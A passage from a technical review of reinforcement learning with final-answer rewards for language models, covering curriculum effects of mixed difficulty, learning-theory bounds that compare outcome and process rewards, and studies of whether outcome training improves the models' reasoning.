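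Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on two general-purpose language models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations for 15 binary variables, and the hardest problems required a chain of 14 dependent steps. They trained the models with GRPO for 800 updates, rewarding only the final answer and its format, then tested them on the hardest problems.

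| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Mixed, up to the hardest | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed, all easier than the test | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since the answer is always 0 or 1, the scores in the top row are about what guessing would achieve. The models in the bottom row trained on chains of at most nine steps, yet they solved more than 90% of the problems that needed 14 steps.

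The gain depends on which difficulty levels are mixed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on three hard levels (13, 14 and 15). Training on very simple problems alone also failed. The contrast was milder for a much smaller model that had already learned from worked solutions to similar problems. It solved 43% of the hardest problems after training on those alone and 85% after mixed training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

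Ran-Milo and colleagues list several limits. The theory covers a one-layer network with simplified attention, one artificial task, and idealised training with exact gradients. Its negative result applies to training sets with no easy examples, within one family of puzzles. They regard the experiments as evidence that the mechanism is relevant to real language models, not as a general account of outcome-based training. Difficulty also has a narrow meaning here, because a harder problem mostly requires more repetitions of the same skill.

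### The flat region

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyses how the obstacle grows with length in a related task. The model starts in one of $d$ states and has to apply $L$ given operations in order. Pre-training has taught it to apply a single operation but not to find the next one, so at first it gives all the operations about equal attention. It earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

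When $L$ exceeds a threshold, the model starts out reaching the right state about once in $d$ attempts, which is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient there (the slope of the average reward) shrinks exponentially with $L$, creating what they call an "exponentially flat region". A small change to the parameters in any direction barely changes the reward, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve the model. The threshold depends on how firmly pre-training has established the one-step skill.

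Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an arbitrary wrong one. Under conditions that keep confusion between the listed operations rare, the pass rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d} + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

and the slope is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. The compounding that lowers the pass rate therefore also flattens the slope. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the expression $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$ is 0.016 for five steps and about $10^{-14}$ for 45. If $\Delta$ rises to 0.95, it is about 0.005 for 45 steps, and the long task has become learnable.

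Short tasks can produce that rise in $\Delta$ because the model uses the same attention parameters for tasks of every length. Huang and colleagues call the result an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns the tasks in order of difficulty even though the trainer mixes them at random.

How steadily the model improves depends on the gaps between task lengths. If each length is only a few times the one before, the longer task starts to provide a signal while the shorter one still does, and progress is steady. If the gap is large, the model has almost mastered the shorter task, and that task's slope has nearly vanished, before the longer one provides any signal. The reward on the longer task then stays near zero for a long time and rises abruptly. Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the correct state after every step avoids this flat region, but this requires worked solutions.

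They tested the idea on language models by asking them to multiply two numbers with the same number of digits, since a model has almost no chance of guessing the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers. When it was trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, its accuracy on the longer problems rose one length after another. With only three, six and nine digits in the mixture, training had long plateaus, and accuracy at nine digits stayed at zero.

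These experiments vary only task length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also need rare skills that easier problems don't use, and training on a smooth range of lengths would not teach those skills.

### Finding evidence in a long document

A task can also be hard because several things have to be right at once. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, consider a model that has to find the relevant passages in a long document and then answer a question about them. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model selects essential passage $j$. They prove that the slope of the expected answer reward, with respect to the model's score for selecting that passage, is at most

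$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar{\delta}_j\,\Pr(E_j)$$

Here $\bar{\delta}_j$ is an upper limit on how much the passage can add to the reward, and $E_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make this one useful.

Suppose a question requires five passages and the model selects each of them independently 20% of the time. The chance that it selects any particular four is $0.2^4$, or 0.0016. In nearly all other attempts, finding the fifth passage makes no difference because the answer is wrong anyway. The slope shrinks this way only when passages are useful in combination. If one passage often suffices for a correct answer, $\Pr(E_j)$ is not small and the model can learn to find that passage from the reward for the answer alone.

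Chen and colleagues add a reward $\alpha_j$ for selecting each essential passage. This adds $\alpha_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$ to the slope, a term that does not include the factor $\Pr(E_j)$. In the example, if $\alpha_j$ equals $\bar{\delta}_j$, the added slope is 625 times the upper limit on the original slope.

In the experiments, the model lists the passages it considers relevant before it answers. The extra reward depends on how many essential passages the list includes and, with less weight, on how many irrelevant ones it includes. The model gets a tenth of this reward regardless of its answer and the rest only if the answer is right. The table gives average scores on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

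| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 65.0 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 75.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |

When the model was rewarded only for its answers, the share of essential passages it found soon stopped rising. With a reward for evidence alone, the 7-billion-parameter model improved quickly on a second test but then got worse.

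The experiment does not show that training on answers alone had to stall. Chen and colleagues removed the questions that each model could already answer well, so the answer-only runs had a narrower range of difficulty to learn from. They tested keeping the easy questions, but only in runs that used the evidence reward, where it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the second test from 38.6 to 35.6. The evidence reward also relied on extra information, because a much larger model had written the questions and marked the essential passages.

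### Easy problems that don't help

Qu and colleagues found stronger evidence against simply adding easy problems. They trained a model on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each, mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but progress then levelled off below what the model achieved by training on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones it solved about 60% of the time, the model solved even fewer hard ones.

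They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training concentrates on problems that already yield a reward and the resulting changes hinder progress on the rest. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated, and helped slightly at best when they were closely related.

This result is compatible with the theorems, but it limits how far they apply. In the chain puzzle and in multiplication, the easy and hard versions require the same skill, whereas two competition problems may have little in common. The mixture also went straight from problems with a 30% pass rate to problems with a pass rate near zero, and Huang and colleagues' analysis predicts a long delay in learning when the gap is that large.

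Making the hard problems themselves easier worked better. Qu and colleagues trained the model on each hard problem both in its original form and with the opening of a human-written solution attached, much like starting the chain puzzle closer to the end. The model then solved about 13% more of the hard problems than it did with any of the mixtures, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

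Hou and colleagues do something similar for coding agents. In one task, a program crashed when it wrote an empty array to disk, and every run in the group failed to fix it. But one failed run passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug. A larger model wrote three alternative ways to continue that run from the end of turn 20, and the agent tried to finish the repair three times from each. The three alternatives led to zero, one and three passes. The agent was then trained on the two that led to a pass, with more weight on the better one. Of the tasks the agent had initially failed, it solved 8.1% after training with GRPO alone and 18.9% after training with GRPO and this method.

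How much a model can learn from the outcome alone depends on the range of difficulty in its training tasks and on what it can already do. The number of steps matters mainly in relation to these two factors. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not learn five-digit multiplication, but Qwen3-4B-Base learned both five-digit and six-digit multiplication without any easier problems in its training set.

Hou and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified show the same dependence on the starting model. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.2% of the problems before training, 15.9% after reinforcement learning alone, and 24.4% when it learned to imitate the larger model's successful repairs before reinforcement learning. Imitation made much less difference for a newer 9-billion-parameter model, which solved 53.2% at the start, 58.4% after reinforcement learning alone, and 59.9% when imitation came first.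 The newer model averaged 83.7 turns per attempt on the training tasks, more than the 60 in the DeepChem example, and it still improved when the only reward was the final test result.

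## Whether step feedback is needed in principle

A better algorithm than GRPO might learn more from the same final reward, so GRPO's weaknesses do not settle whether that reward is enough. Learning theorists study this question by working out how many attempts the best possible algorithm would need. Three papers give answers that seem to conflict but are compatible, because they differ in where the data come from, what counts as a state, and what information a process reward contains. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome rewards are nearly as good as process rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for many tasks but constructs one where process rewards are exponentially better. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds an exponential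 gap between the two for text that a model writes token by token.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Jia and colleagues study offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of trajectories from some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. With process rewards, the dataset lists a reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$ for every step $h$. With outcome rewards, it lists only each trajectory's total reward $R$, which lies between 0 and 1. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory.

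What the learner can conclude about a new policy $\pi$ depends on coverage, meaning how often the data include the things $\pi$ would do. There are two ways to measure this:

$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\text{off}}(\tau)} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{P_{\pi}^{h}(s,a)}{P_{\text{off}}^{h}(s,a)}$$

Here $P_{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $P_{\pi}^{h}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. $P_{\text{off}}$ gives the same probabilities under $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Large values of either ratio mean poor coverage.

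Suppose a task has 60 steps with two buttons at each, and the state is just the step number. The data come from random pressing, and the new policy always presses the left button. At each step, half the trajectories have a left press, so the state-action coverage $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. Only one trajectory in $2^{60}$ consists entirely of left presses, so the trajectory coverage $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about $10^{18}$. With process rewards, state-action coverage is enough, because the learner can average the rewards for pressing left at each step. With only total rewards, the simplest analysis depends on trajectory coverage, which is why many researchers thought outcome rewards were fundamentally worse.

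Jia and colleagues recover the missing rewards by least squares. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose predicted totals best match the observed ones:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

In the button example, this is an ordinary regression that estimates how much each press adds to the total. The learner fits the rewards on half the data, uses them to fill in the other half, and then runs any offline algorithm that expects process rewards. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the predicted value of any policy is at most of the order of

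$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories. For a fixed error, $n$ therefore grows as $H^3$. If coverage stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by eight.

Errors in $\hat r$ can cancel across steps. If $\hat r$ is too high at step 3 and too low by the same amount at step 40, the totals still fit, but a new policy might take the first action and not the second, so the errors would no longer cancel. The proof addresses this with the Markov property, under which what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Any route into a state can therefore be followed by any route out of it. If the error before the state varied from route to route, no fixed error afterwards could cancel it every time, and some totals would fit badly. So when the fit is good, the error on the way into a commonly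 visited state $s$ must be close to one constant, $c(s)$, and the error on the way out must be close to $-c(s)$. This constraint can fail only in states that are rare in the data, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ limits how often a new policy can reach them.

The same argument implies that the recovered reward for an individual step can be wrong. The error at one step is roughly $c(s_{h+1}) - c(s_h)$, and these differences cancel over a complete trajectory. The learner can therefore compare policies accurately without knowing the true reward at each step.

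Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much more data is needed when an algorithm sees only the total reward of each trajectory. If each of $H$ steps can earn up to 1 and coverage is good, the best possible algorithm needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when it sees every reward. For 60 steps, that is about 60 times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their hardest case has only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra data is needed entirely because many rewards are summed into one number.

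They also show how much depends on the outcome being a sum. If the reward is 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories even when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is a small constant. Suppose one button is right at each of the 60 steps and a single wrong press makes the reward zero. Random data still have a $C_{\text{sa}}$ of 2, but almost every trajectory gets zero reward. We could make the outcome a sum again by recording in the state whether all presses so far were right, since the reward would then depend only on the last state and action. But random pressing would reach the rewarded final state and action only about once in $2^{60}$ attempts, so coverage would fail instead.

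### When the learner gathers its own data

A learner that chooses its own actions doesn't depend on someone else's dataset, but it has to find the informative parts of the task. Chen, Jia and colleagues measure how hard this is by coverability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{P_{\pi}^{h}(s,a)}{\mu^{h}(s,a)}$$

This is the coverage that the best data distribution $\mu$ would give for all the policies under consideration. It depends on the task and those policies, not on any existing dataset. In the button example with the step number as the state, it is 2, because an even mixture of left and right presses covers both presses at every step.

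They give an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. This is within a factor of about $H$ of a comparable algorithm with process rewards. Their algorithm searches for a reward function and a value function that jointly fit the data and predict a high return, then runs the policy they imply. This optimism leads it to test promising actions on which it has little data.

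Learning the rewards first and planning afterwards can fail, for example in a two-step problem where the first action makes no difference and the second has two options.

| | First step | Second step, option 1 | Second step, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistaken model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both rows give a total of 0.39 for option 2, so trying option 2 never exposes the mistake. The mistaken model predicts a total of 0.38 for option 1, so the learner has no reason to try it and never observes the true total of 0.40. The loss is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind will never correct the mistake.

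### A problem where the total hides the clues

The exponential gap in the same paper also comes from a task with only two steps, so the length of the trajectory plays no part in it. The agent has to find a hidden direction $v$ among $M$ candidate directions in $d$-dimensional space. Its first action is to name a candidate $a$. The second state simply records that choice, and the second action has no effect. The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how closely the guess aligns with the hidden direction. It is 1 for the right candidate and at most 2/3 for every other. The average rewards at the two steps are

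$$r_1 = \tfrac13\Big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max\big(0,\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23\big)\Big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\Big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\Big]$$

Adding them cancels the alignment:

$$r_1+r_2 = \tfrac23+\tfrac13\max\big(0,\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23\big)$$

The average total is 7/9 for the right candidate and exactly 2/3 for every other candidate. A learner that sees only a noisy pass or fail based on this total cannot tell whether a wrong guess was close, so it has to test candidates one at a time. The construction allows about $1.5^{d/2}$ candidates, which is roughly 640 million when $d$ is 100.

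The task is easy with process rewards because the second reward falls steadily as the guess aligns better with $v$, so even a bad guess gives a measurement of $v$. Standard methods for linear problems then need a number of attempts that grows only as $d^2$.

The coverability theorem still holds here. The agent can go straight to any of the $M$ candidates, so no data distribution covers them all with a ratio below $M$, and the theorem's bound is also exponential in $d$. Process rewards help because each one has a simple linear structure that their sum lacks. The construction proves that outcome rewards are not always equivalent to process rewards, but it relies on two rewards that cancel almost perfectly. This cancellation cannot occur if the agent earns nothing until a final test.

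### One correct sequence

The papers define process rewards differently. In the papers by Jia and colleagues and by Chen, Jia and colleagues, process rewards are the step rewards that add up to the total. In the DeepChem task, these are 59 zeros and the test result, so listing them separately would add no information beyond that result. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu instead assume an exact check, after every token, of whether the text so far matches the correct response. This check shows whether the attempt can still succeed, which the final result does not show until the end.

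In their model, each prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, and each token comes from a vocabulary of $k$. The outcome reward is 1 only if all $N$ tokens are right. Suppose the base model picks every token uniformly at random. A whole response is then correct with probability $k^{-N}$, and the learner needs about $k^N$ attempts to see one success. With a check after each token, the learner can guess the first token until it is right, which takes about $k$ tries, then keep it and move on to the second. The whole response then takes about $Nk$ checks.

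The full theorems concern training a model that also answers new prompts correctly, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of reward checks that suffices from a uniform base model is

$$\frac{k^N+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\ \text{ with outcome rewards,}\qquad \frac{Nk+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\ \text{ with process rewards}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's fixed internal features separate right tokens from wrong ones.

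A trained model does much better than chance, and the gap narrows quickly as the model improves. The table shows the average amount of sampling needed to find one correct 60-token response when every token has the same chance of being right.

| Chance that the next token is right | Whole attempts, outcome reward | Single-token checks, process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform over 10 tokens) | $10^{60}$ | 600 |
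| 50% | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 120 |
| 80% | 650,000 | 75 |
| 95% | 22 | 63 |
| 99% | 1.8 | 61 |

Each whole attempt costs 60 tokens, so process rewards still save work in the last row, but by a factor of less than two.

For a general base model, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace these fixed chances with a "likelihood quantile", the value that the model's probability of giving the whole correct response falls below on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Training with outcome rewards to an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of checks roughly proportional to one over this value. With process rewards, the relevant probability is that of the least likely correct token in each response, which can be far higher. Outcome training therefore works well on prompts where the base model already has a reasonable chance of success, but needs many more checks on prompts where the model is close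 to guessing.

In the worst case, no algorithm limited to outcome rewards can do much better. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) contains a similar result for algorithms that can only sample responses from a model and check them. For these algorithms, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient for whole sequences.

An experiment on an artificial task shows the barrier. The correct responses were 128 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and the prompts fell into 32 clusters. In four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training ran for 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each, so the model made about 512,000 attempts at prompts from those four clusters. With outcome rewards, its chance of success on those prompts stayed at zero and its overall error levelled off, whereas both continued to improve with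 process rewards.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The post-trained model did better on most of the range, but both models got no correct answers on some problems. This is weak evidence of a hard limit, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

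They reconcile their lower bound with the offline theorem by distinguishing the data needed to learn a reward function from the search needed to find a good response. Jia and colleagues count the trajectories needed for learning, while the lower bound is on the number of responses a learner must score during search, even with a perfect reward function. Coverage also helps explain the difference. When a model writes text, the state is everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. With data from a uniform model, $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the correct response is $k^N$, so the offline bound is also exponential.

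### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

Without an exact checker, a developer can build process rewards from outcomes by restarting from intermediate states and recording how often some policy $\mu$ succeeds. This gives estimates of the action-value $Q^\mu$ and the advantage $A^\mu$. Jia and colleagues prove that an accurate advantage is a safe process reward whichever policy $\mu$ is, and that $Q^\mu$ is not. The proof rests on a standard identity:

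$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Each advantage is the average change in $\mu$'s expected final reward caused by one action. Over a trajectory, these changes add up to the final reward minus $\mu$'s expected reward at the start. That starting value is the same whichever policy is being evaluated, so the policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes the true reward.

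Adding up Q-values counts the same expected future rewards more than once. In the paper's counterexample, the agent first goes to room B or room C, earning nothing, and then chooses a good or a bad action. In B, the good action earns 1 and the bad action earns 0. In C, the good action earns 2/3 and the bad action earns 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to B and would take the bad action in either room.

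| Route, with the good action at the end | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes summed Q-values goes to C and loses 1/3 of a point, because it gets 1/2 for entering a room where $\mu$ would do fairly well and then also gets the reward from that room. The policy gradient can still weight each action by its own Q-value, as shown earlier, because it does not add up later Q-values as if they were further rewards.

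The theorem guarantees that the goal is right, but it doesn't guarantee a useful signal for reaching it. It requires accurate advantages in every state that a policy might reach, and the possible loss grows with the horizon and the estimation error. A weak $\mu$ also produces tiny advantages. If $\mu$ guesses each of 60 binary tokens at random and only one sequence is correct, the right first token raises its chance of success from $2^{-60}$ to $2^{-59}$. An exact check would give that token a reward of 1, but the advantage is too small to detect in practice by running $\mu$ to the end. Advantages estimated from outcomes can therefore have the same problem as the outcome reward itself, which is that successes are too rare to observe.

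### Which assumptions fit long agent tasks

Coding agents usually gather their own data, so the second and third papers apply to them better than the offline theorem does. Their reward also depends on everything working together at the end, much as in the all-success case, so the base model's chance of completing the whole task matters a great deal. Golubev and colleagues' agent succeeded often enough from the start to learn on many tasks. The barrier is a more realistic concern for the hard tasks in Hou and colleagues' experiment, which the starting model almost never solved.

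The definition of a state is less clear. If a state is the full text so far, two agents that make the same edits in a different order are in different states, and coverage is extremely poor. But their files may be identical, in which case the same next command would work for both. If a model learns to treat such histories alike, its situation is closer to the one the offline theorem assumes than this definition suggests. The theory has also been useful in practice for single responses. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplified the proof about cancelling errors and built on it a training method that uses only outcome rewards. The method scored 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on average across six mathematics tests.

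Several assumptions behind the exponential gap do not fit agents. A repair task has many correct solutions, which a vast number of command sequences can reach, and an agent can undo a mistake, so $k^{-N}$ greatly understates its chance of success. Also, no one has an exact check for every step. Opening a file at turn 12 is not simply correct or incorrect, and the process reward models trained to judge such steps make mistakes.

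The lower bounds also describe the worst tasks that satisfy their assumptions, where success on some prompts may reveal little about the rest. Real tasks often share skills, as the short and long chains did in the theorem on easy examples. This overlap probably helped Hou and colleagues' agent improve on hard tasks when its only feedback was a final test result.

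## What models trained on final results learn about steps

The theorems don't rule out that outcome rewards can work, so the next test is to examine the steps of models trained this way. Scores alone can't show whether the steps improved, because a model can give more right answers without reasoning any better. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the reasoning behind an answer, and some comes from agents that search for information.

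### Right answers and right reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer also favours correct reasoning, meaning reasoning that is accurate and complete. Their main assumption is that a right answer is more likely when the reasoning is correct (probability $\alpha$) than when it is flawed (probability $\beta$).

If a fraction $p_c$ of the attempts at a question reason correctly, the average reward is $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, which lies between $\beta$ and $\alpha$. Attempts with correct reasoning therefore do better than average. In a large group, their expected GRPO advantage and that of flawed attempts are

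$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 30% of attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$) and flawed reasoning 20% of the time ($\beta = 0.2$). Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +1.00, and flawed reasoning gets −0.43. But a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound one, and such attempts make up 34% of the right answers. Training also favours correct reasoning less strongly when flawed reasoning often succeeds. On an easier question with $\beta = 0.8$, the average advantage for correct reasoning falls to +0.19. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that correct reasoning succeeds more often can fail.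 For example, a false shortcut from pre-training may happen to give right answers, and training would then strengthen it.

They tested the argument on Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it by outcome training on mathematics. Such comparisons usually use Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Yang Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that trained models lead when K is 1, but that their base models overtake them when K is large. They suggested that training only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

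Wen and colleagues count an attempt only if the answer and the reasoning are both right. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet that standard, their measure is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

This is the chance that K randomly selected attempts include at least one of the $D$. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of reasoning three times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

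On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it came out after the base model's training data ended. The base model reached many right answers through bad reasoning. In a 2024 problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, it assumed that the rhombus was a square and still gave the right answer, 480. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model has many chances to get one right by luck in a thousand attempts.

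The advantage was less apparent on two easier problem sets, which the base model could already solve within a few tries. There was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also reproduced the training to see when the reasoning improved. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose throughout training, but more slowly than the share of answers that were right. After 180 rounds, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little to correct those flaws, because a group in which every answer is right provides no training signal.

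This is good evidence that answer-only rewards can improve reasoning in mathematics, though it comes from one main pair of models and relies on an automatic judge. The comparison would be misleading if the judge overrated the longer reasoning that outcome training tends to produce.

### New solutions or better odds

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome training mostly reweights solutions the base model could already find. They prove that training on a model's own attempts cannot teach it a solution it gives zero probability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so, taken literally, this result rules out no solutions. Wu and colleagues therefore ask which solutions are likely enough to appear in a large sample.

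They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a version trained with ProRL, a long course of reinforcement learning with measures to keep the model exploring. Each model attempted every mathematics problem up to 8,192 times and every problem in five other sets, which covered science, programming, factual questions, logic and language, up to 2,048 times. The table shows their total counts.

| Problems solved by | Mathematics, six sets | Other subjects, five sets |
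|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 854 |
| Base model only | 59 | 76 |
| Trained model only | 3 | 23 |
| Neither | 136 | 450 |

After training, the model failed to solve 135 problems it had solved before and solved 26 it had not. Some of these changes are luck, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 8,192 would go unsolved in 37% of sets of 8,192 attempts. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

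The counts include every right answer, whatever the reasoning, so the base model may have guessed some of the "lost" mathematics problems. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for programming, where the trained model lost 17 problems and gained 7. The lost problems are also ones that the trained model fails in thousands of attempts. On a single attempt, it did much better than the base model, with average accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 31% to 46%.

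Rewarding correct answers doesn't inevitably cause these losses. Wu and colleagues show that ideal training, with no penalty for drifting from the base model, would discard the wrong solutions and keep the right ones in the same proportions. If the base model finds one correct solution 8% of the time and the only other one 2% of the time, ideal training would raise them to 80% and 20%. Actual training uses a limited number of attempts, so a rare correct solution may never appear in them, and its probability can fall as training reinforces the common ones.

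Final answers also became less varied. Wu and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average entropy across five mathematics sets fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This is weak evidence of lost ability, because most of these questions have a single right answer, so giving fewer wrong answers also reduces variety.

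Some results suggest that training on final results does more than reweight whole solutions the base model could already produce. On a few puzzles in a collection called Reasoning Gym, including colouring a network of 20 points, the trained model came close to solving everything, while the base model did poorly even with thousands of attempts. On others, such as counting animals' legs, the trained model no longer found some solutions that the base model found. Wen and colleagues cite tests in which another outcome-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, showed statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts. The 2026 multiplication experiments described earlier are also hard to explain as reweighting alone, because a model trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to multiply numbers that it could not learn to multiply from the long problems alone.

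On long tasks, reweighting the steps a model already takes can, in effect, add new solutions. If training raises the model's reliability from 50% to 95% per step, a 60-step task goes from practically impossible to feasible, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Each step was already common in the base model, but the base model would almost never have completed all 60.

Wu and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this. They took the trained model's reasoning on the three Olympiad problems that only it solved, and measured each model's perplexity on that text, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. The base model's perplexity was 1.52 and the trained model's was 1.32. Wu and colleagues conclude that these solutions were already within the base model's range but unlikely. Over 1,000 tokens, however, a gap of that size makes the exact text about $10^{61}$ times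 less likely under the base model. Much of that factor reflects wording rather than method, and any model tends to assign a higher probability to its own text. Even so, a small difference per token is consistent with a very large difference in what a model can complete.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

Outcome rewards can improve a model's written reasoning only if the reasoning affects the answer. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where it doesn't, which the paper calls reward bypass. The models studied reason about the next word in a passage and then predict it, but the mathematics applies to any reward that depends only on the answer.

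Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer, with a reward $g(y)$. The model writes the reasoning first, so the probability of the whole response is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x) = \log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The policy gradient therefore splits into two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

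The first term improves the answer given the reasoning, and the second improves the reasoning itself. $Q(x,z)$ is the average reward the model earns after writing $z$.

Now suppose the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities whatever it has written. $Q(x,z)$ is then the same for every $z$ and can be factored out, so for each question the second term becomes

$$Q(x)\sum_z \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x) = 0$$

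It is zero for the same reason that training, on average, makes a useless command neither more nor less likely. Here the same is true of the entire chain of reasoning, while the first term can still make the answers more accurate.

Bypass can also be partial. If good reasoning raises the chance of success from 70% to 75%, its average reward advantage comes only from that five-point difference. In Wen and colleagues' argument, complete bypass on a question makes $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, so their result no longer shows that training favours correct reasoning there.

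The theorem describes what happens once a model's answer no longer depends on its reasoning, but it doesn't prove that outcome training causes this. The two terms also share parameters, so updates that improve the answer can change the reasoning as a side effect.

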